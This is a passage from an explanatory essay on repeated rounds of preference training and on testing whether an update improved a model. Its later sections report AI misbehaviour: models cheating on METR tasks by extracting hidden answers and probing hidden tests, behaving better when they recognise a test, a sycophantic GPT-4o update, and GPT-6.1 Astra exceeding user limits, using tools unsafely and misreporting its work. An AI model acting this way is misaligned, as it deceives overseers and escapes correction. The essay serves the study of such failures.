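The policy depends on the sum of all the reward models so far, so old errors keep affecting it until later scores outweigh them. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) uses the same form of update with value estimates in place of rewards, and its algorithm directly approximates the average of all previous estimates.

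In the three-answer example, each round with the faulty reward model divides the odds of a correct answer over a persuasive one by 2.7, and each round with the corrected model multiplies them by 55. After four faulty rounds, one corrected round returns the policy to 97 per cent correct. After ten, one corrected round brings it to only 7 per cent, whereas restarting gives 96 per cent.

Training on samples makes recovery even harder. After ten faulty rounds, only about one response in 700 is correct, so most batches contain no correct response for the corrected reward model to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues likewise say the policy failed to recover because its entropy had fallen, meaning that its responses had become too uniform.

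Restarting discards useful learning along with the errors. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the compromise method could match or overtake restarting after more rounds. The compromise method improved considerably with the larger reward model.

Continuing from the last model can amplify other habits too. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studied repeated direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. When each cycle continued from the last model, the trait being studied, such as an inclination towards "bliss", often grew stronger, and in some runs it reached an extreme. Without this continuation, amplification occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, and it stopped after the second cycle.

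Wolf and colleagues relate the whole loop to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are later applied to. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the responses of the policy it produced would reproduce it. A theorem from that field guarantees convergence to a stable model, but one of its conditions is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that PPO generally violates this condition. Stability also wouldn't guarantee a good policy, because a reward model can correctly score every response its policy produces and still score better responses too low if the policy never produces them.

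The experiments used small models, with a neural network as the judge. Unlike a human judge, the network doesn't get tired, change its preferences or become susceptible to new kinds of persuasion, and its preferences may be easier for another network to learn. The ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over to large models than the number of useful rounds or the KL at which the first round collapsed.

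### How many rounds help?

Several recent studies report results for each round of preference training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) trains a model to write better chat responses. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains one to rewrite mathematical proofs, and *POET* (2025) trains models to rewrite prompts for image generators. In *AIR* (2025), a judge repeatedly refines the training instructions, so each round changes the data for fine-tuning.

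| Study | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *TPMM-DPO*, ordinary repeated DPO | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.1-nano | 28.7 in round 2, 23.4 in round 3 |
| *ImProver 2* | Proof length, modularity and dependencies | Best in round 2 or 3, then level or worse |
| *POET* | Win rate judged by GPT-4o | Rose for six rounds, then fell |
| *AIR* | Hard-constraint score on FollowBench, a test of following instructions | 46.4 at the start, 54.5 in round 3, 53.3 in round 5 |

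The stopping points vary too much to suggest a general limit on the number of rounds. *POET* used 10,000 examples per round from a dataset of about 60,000, so its decline began when it started to reuse examples. That fits the view that the gains come from new data rather than repetition, although the run can't separate the effect of reuse from that of the extra rounds. The match between text and image still improved after round six, but image quality and aesthetics got worse. *ImProver 2* interprets its plateau as a sign that the model had already learned the most common and useful ways to rewrite a proof, which left only narrower or noisier examples.

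The decline in *TPMM-DPO* depended on the reference policy. The win rate in round 3 was 31.6 instead of 23.4 when the reference was a simple average of earlier models, and 38.8 when it was an average with learned weights. Like the anchor for image generators, this averaging keeps the reference from fully matching the latest policy.

The results above don't include direct measurements of human preferences. A win rate judged by GPT-4o measures how often GPT-4o picks the policy's response over another, so a policy can raise its win rate by learning to produce the kind of response GPT-4o picks, without becoming more useful.

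### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

Meta has tested repeated rounds on real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta collected new conversations and human preferences, retrained the reward models, and trained a new chat model from Llama 3.1 70B.

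After the public launch, they compared eight new versions with the existing model in week-long randomised tests. Seven increased both the breadth and the depth of user engagement, by up to 8.8 and 19.4 per cent respectively. Training the chat model caused only part of these gains, because they also added image generation to the product, which raised breadth in two of the versions.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, far more than usual, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. Engagement breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 12 also used many more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the first reward model, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treat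 65 as the limit. Engagement rose again in the next three versions.

Their tests of the reward models show how quickly the labels go out of date. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each reward model predicted correctly, using batches of comparisons from late 2024:

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
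| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Every reward model did poorly on later batches until it was retrained, and it then kept its accuracy on the old ones. For conversations that annotators held live with the model, accuracy on later batches before retraining was only 50 to 55 per cent, when guessing would score 50. The batches may also differ in their users and topics, so changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop. Still, this is direct evidence that a reward model that accurately judges one policy's responses can be nearly useless for judging the next policy's.

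The prompts need refreshing as well. In one test, Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Engagement depth was 10.6 per cent higher with the first copy.

Engagement is the true reward in this project only because Meta chose it as the goal. By version 7, the model's score on a mathematics test had fallen to 50.5 per cent, from 68.0 for Nie and colleagues' Llama 3 baseline.

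### Models that grade themselves

Fresh labels are expensive, so some developers let the model grade its own responses. This feedback is new in every round but contains no information from outside the model.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of the loop, in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With a KL penalty of weight 1 from the previous policy, solving a round exactly squares each response's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, the right one 40 per cent and another wrong one 10 per cent. The right answer's share falls to 38 per cent after one round, 29 after two and 14 after three. If the right answer had started at 50 per cent and the main wrong one at 40, the right answer's share would have risen to 86 per cent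 after three rounds. These changes compound faster than they would under a fixed reward, because the exponent on the original probabilities doubles every round.

Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. However, by their definition, the model fails when it gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half. Their theorem therefore guarantees that the model becomes confident and consistent, which it can do while giving wrong answers.

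Another common method is majority voting. The model answers a question many times, and each response earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer can still raise accuracy for a while. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems, the model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and a particular wrong one 50 per cent of the time. Average accuracy starts at 44 per cent. If each problem's answers could change independently, exact training would raise accuracy to 60 per cent and no further, because the model would always be right on the first group and always wrong on the second.

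A neural network can do worse, because it can also earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote over 32 responses per problem (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025). With two of three training sets, its best accuracy on new problems matched that of training with the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, then collapsed. As it collapsed, the model's reward for agreeing with itself and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

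*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a similar example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. Both responses earned full reward because all the other responses to the same question gave the same final answer.

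Shafayat and colleagues found that stopping training early preserves the best version of the model. They suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which requires a little of the outside feedback that self-grading was meant to replace.

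## How can developers tell whether a round of training helped?

Theory can guarantee improvement in advance only for steps thousands of times smaller than the ones developers take. Developers can instead train however seems to work, test the new policy, and keep the old one unless the test shows that the new one is better. This check works even if the values are inaccurate, the steps are large or the training reward is wrong. But the test has to measure the true reward precisely enough to tell two similar policies apart.

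In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced the old one only if the new one won more than 55 per cent of them. An equally strong network would pass by luck about 2 per cent of the time, while one that truly wins 52 per cent of games would fail about nine times in ten. DeepMind dropped this test in the program's successor, AlphaZero, and updated a single network continuously. AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, so a program can become very strong without a test at every step. Go is unusually easy to test because winning is exactly what the designers want.

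### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm built around such a test. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return and an error rate $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$. It is meant for applications where even trying out a bad policy is harmful, so the test uses only records of what earlier policies did.

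To estimate a new policy's return from old records, the algorithm multiplies each episode's return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the product of its probability ratios (new policy over old). The identity for whole language-model responses uses the same weighting. Suppose the old policy shows advert A 80 per cent of the time and advert B 20 per cent, while the new one shows A 20 per cent and B 80 per cent. Each record of B then counts four times and each record of A counts a quarter. If A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, the weighted records average 0.58, which is what the new policy would earn.

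The drawback is again variance. Over ten such choices in a row, an episode that shows B every time has a weight of about a million, and the old policy produces one only once in ten million episodes. The algorithm therefore needs a lower bound that allows for rare, huge values. The safest of the three that Thomas and colleagues tried caps each weighted return at some number $c$ and calculates

$$\bar Y - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

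where $\bar Y$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the capped values and $n$ is the number of episodes. No weighted return is negative, so capping can only lower the average and the bound stays valid. A low cap throws away real returns, while a high one increases the last term. The algorithm picks $c$ using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the rest.

For example, if 1,000 episodes have an average of 0.60, a standard deviation of 0.5, a cap of 5 and a $\delta$ of 5 per cent, the safe bound is about 0.51. The new policy therefore passes if the minimum is 0.50 but not if it is 0.55. An ordinary t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, gives a bound of 0.57. With the same average and standard deviation, passing at 0.55 takes about 2,100 episodes with the safe bound and about 270 with the t-test.

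The third bound uses the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. In a simulation with similarly skewed data, the safe bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, as intended, but neither the bootstrap nor the t-test can guarantee that rate for every distribution.

The acceptance rule works as follows:

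1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound on the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the old policy.

The separate test set matters because a search that tried many policies on the same data would probably find one that passed by luck. If 100 inadequate policies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 99 per cent of the time.

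When data are scarce, the search considers only mixtures of a new policy and the initial one, to keep the candidate from fitting chance patterns in the training set. The algorithm chooses the mixing fraction by testing candidates on held-out parts of that set. Conservative policy iteration uses the same kind of mixture, but to limit changes in the states visited.

On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the algorithms could approve a better policy after 900 episodes with the safe bound, or 400 when the search used mixtures. With the bootstrap, they needed as few as 50. They wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time on this task, below the permitted 5 per cent, and never did so on a small grid world or an advertising problem built from a large company's data. Thomas and colleagues found that conservative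 policy iteration would need more than 1,400 episodes, the most their plots covered, to make a single change on the grid world.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that this kind of testing takes a lot of computation. Their own method proves an improvement before adopting the new policy, but the guaranteed improvement is a gain minus the error in the value estimates, so the guarantee fails when the error exceeds the gain. They can shrink the error by running extra episodes from every state the new policy visits, but the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

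Thomas and colleagues also run their test repeatedly, with the minimum fixed at the initial policy's estimated return. The algorithm switches only to a policy that it predicts will beat all the earlier ones, but the guarantee covers only the minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, returns could rise to 0.8 and then fall to 0.6 without violating the guarantee. A user who wants something closer to monotone improvement can raise the minimum after each success, but this makes the next test harder to pass.

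In their experiments with repeated tests, Thomas and colleagues kept adding to the old test data, because discarding it after each success would have left too little. The theory doesn't cover this reuse, since earlier results on that data influence which policies reach later tests. They consider the resulting bias small. Developers who check every new version against the same benchmark run a similar risk of bias.

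### What it costs to detect a small gain

For language models, developers usually don't need importance weights, because they can run the new policy on test prompts before any user sees it. They can then compare its success rate with the old policy's.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the old and new success rates. By the usual standards, a test should have a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent trials needed for each policy is then about

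$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

| Change in success rate | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50 to 60 per cent | 385 |
| 50 to 55 per cent | 1,560 |
| 50 to 51 per cent | 39,000 |
| 50 to 50.1 per cent | 3.9 million |

In Cai and colleagues' best mathematics run, the average step gained 0.08 points, and confirming a gain that small would take about six million trials per policy. Confirming the gain from the whole run would take about two dozen. Developers can therefore test whether a run helped, but testing each step is impractical.

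Giving both policies the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. If the policies get different results on only 10 per cent of questions, about 7,800 questions are enough to detect a one-point gain. This works when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. If both policies solve every question about half the time, they disagree on half the questions by chance, and using the same questions no longer helps. Asking the same 500 questions many times doesn't remove the need for more questions, because the policies' scores on other questions remain uncertain.

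### Twenty tests in a row

If a developer tests 20 harmful updates in succession and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, the developer can allow each harmful update only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing, and detecting a one-point gain then takes about 67,000 trials per policy.

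A strict test also rejects some useful updates. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain rejects a fifth of them, and a much larger share if the gains are smaller than it was designed to detect.

Many developers prefer to accept an update unless the test shows harm, but this rule can let small losses through. With 500 trials per policy and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a policy that is one point worse passes 91 per cent of the time. If each new version is compared only with the previous one, about 18 of 20 such updates would pass, lowering a success rate of 50 per cent by about 18 points. A second comparison, with a fixed early version, would detect a total loss of 10 points 94 per cent of the time.

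The number of measures matters as well as the number of rounds. Suppose a developer tests for harm on 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and rejects any update that looks worse on at least one. The developer would reject an update that changes nothing 64 per cent of the time. Requiring stronger evidence on each measure reduces these false alarms but makes real losses easier to miss.

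### When more data makes the test worse

In the three-answer example, where persuasive wrong answers score highest on the proxy, moving from $\lambda = 5$ to $\lambda = 10$ raises the average proxy score from 0.79 to 0.84 but lowers the share of correct answers from 88 to 80 per cent. If the acceptance test uses the same proxy, with a 5 per cent error rate and 100 responses from each policy, the worse policy passes 89 per cent of the time. With 1,000 responses it passes almost every time, because the extra data reduce the uncertainty about the average proxy score but don't correct the error in the proxy itself.

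A measure without the same blind spot needs far less data to detect the loss. If someone could judge correctness directly, about 315 judgements per policy would usually be enough.

A policy can also learn to exploit the test itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

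| How METR scored the detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval around the lowest doesn't include either of the others. A predecessor with a horizon of 20 hours would be better than GPT-5.6 Sol under one scoring rule and worse under another. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR writes that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

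METR didn't compare the model before and after a round of training, so its results can't show whether any round helped. They do show that a developer must decide what counts as success before a confidence interval can be interpreted. It is sensible to count cheating as failure in an acceptance test, but the test can count only the cheating that someone detects. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, and writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

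Test results can also mislead developers when a model recognises a test and behaves better in it. Suppose an old model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises a fifth of the tests and never breaks the rule in those. Its measured rate is 8 per cent. A new model breaks the rule in 12 per cent of real tasks but recognises half the tests, so its measured rate is 6 per cent. The new model scores better even though it breaks the rule more often in real tasks.

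Models that recognise a test don't always behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was for, yet obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models. An acceptance test depends much more on ranking models correctly than on their exact scores, but the ranking can be wrong if training changes how often the model recognises a test.

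### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop it. Before release, the company ran fixed tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts, and a trial with a small number of users. The fixed tests generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some experts reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

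The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial also counted these ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, so a larger trial could easily have made the case for release look stronger.

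Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. A reward signal can be harmless while another signal outweighs it, then become harmful when the other signal weakens, so testing the changes separately can't replace testing the combined model.

The episode is good evidence that an update can pass several kinds of test and still make a model worse in an important way. It is weaker evidence about strict monotone improvement, because OpenAI's account gives no before-and-after scores and so doesn't establish that the average true return fell. The update also combined several changes, so nobody can attribute the harm to the reward alone. Because the old model was still available, OpenAI could limit the damage by restoring it in about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when trial results were good.

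### The model that OpenAI held back

By 2026, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before using GPT-6 Astra even internally. It also retested the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) from earlier rounds of testing. Retesting helps catch known failures if they return, but developers need new tests to find new kinds of failure.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, didn't pass OpenAI's internal safety tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled its October release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop halfway, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also reported what it had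 done less reliably. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations that the Journal's report didn't name.

Here the acceptance rule worked as intended, because OpenAI kept the older model in service. The case also shows that training can improve a model on one measure and worsen it on another, even when the company is looking for such losses. Whether the true return fell depends on how much the designers value permission and honesty compared with finished work. A reward that favours persistence over asking first could have caused the pattern, but so could other faults, and OpenAI planned to investigate.

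A test protects only against the failures it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, although both concern a model exceeding its authority. A score of zero also calls for some caution, because a model that fails 3 per cent of the time would still get through 100 runs without a failure about once in 20 attempts.

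OpenAI's next release shows that a model can pass without improving on every measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, so thezvi argues that similar scores suggest alignment got worse. The increase in test recognition is a good reason to doubt that equal scores mean equal behaviour, but the scores alone don't show a decline, since OpenAI's own study found that recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better.
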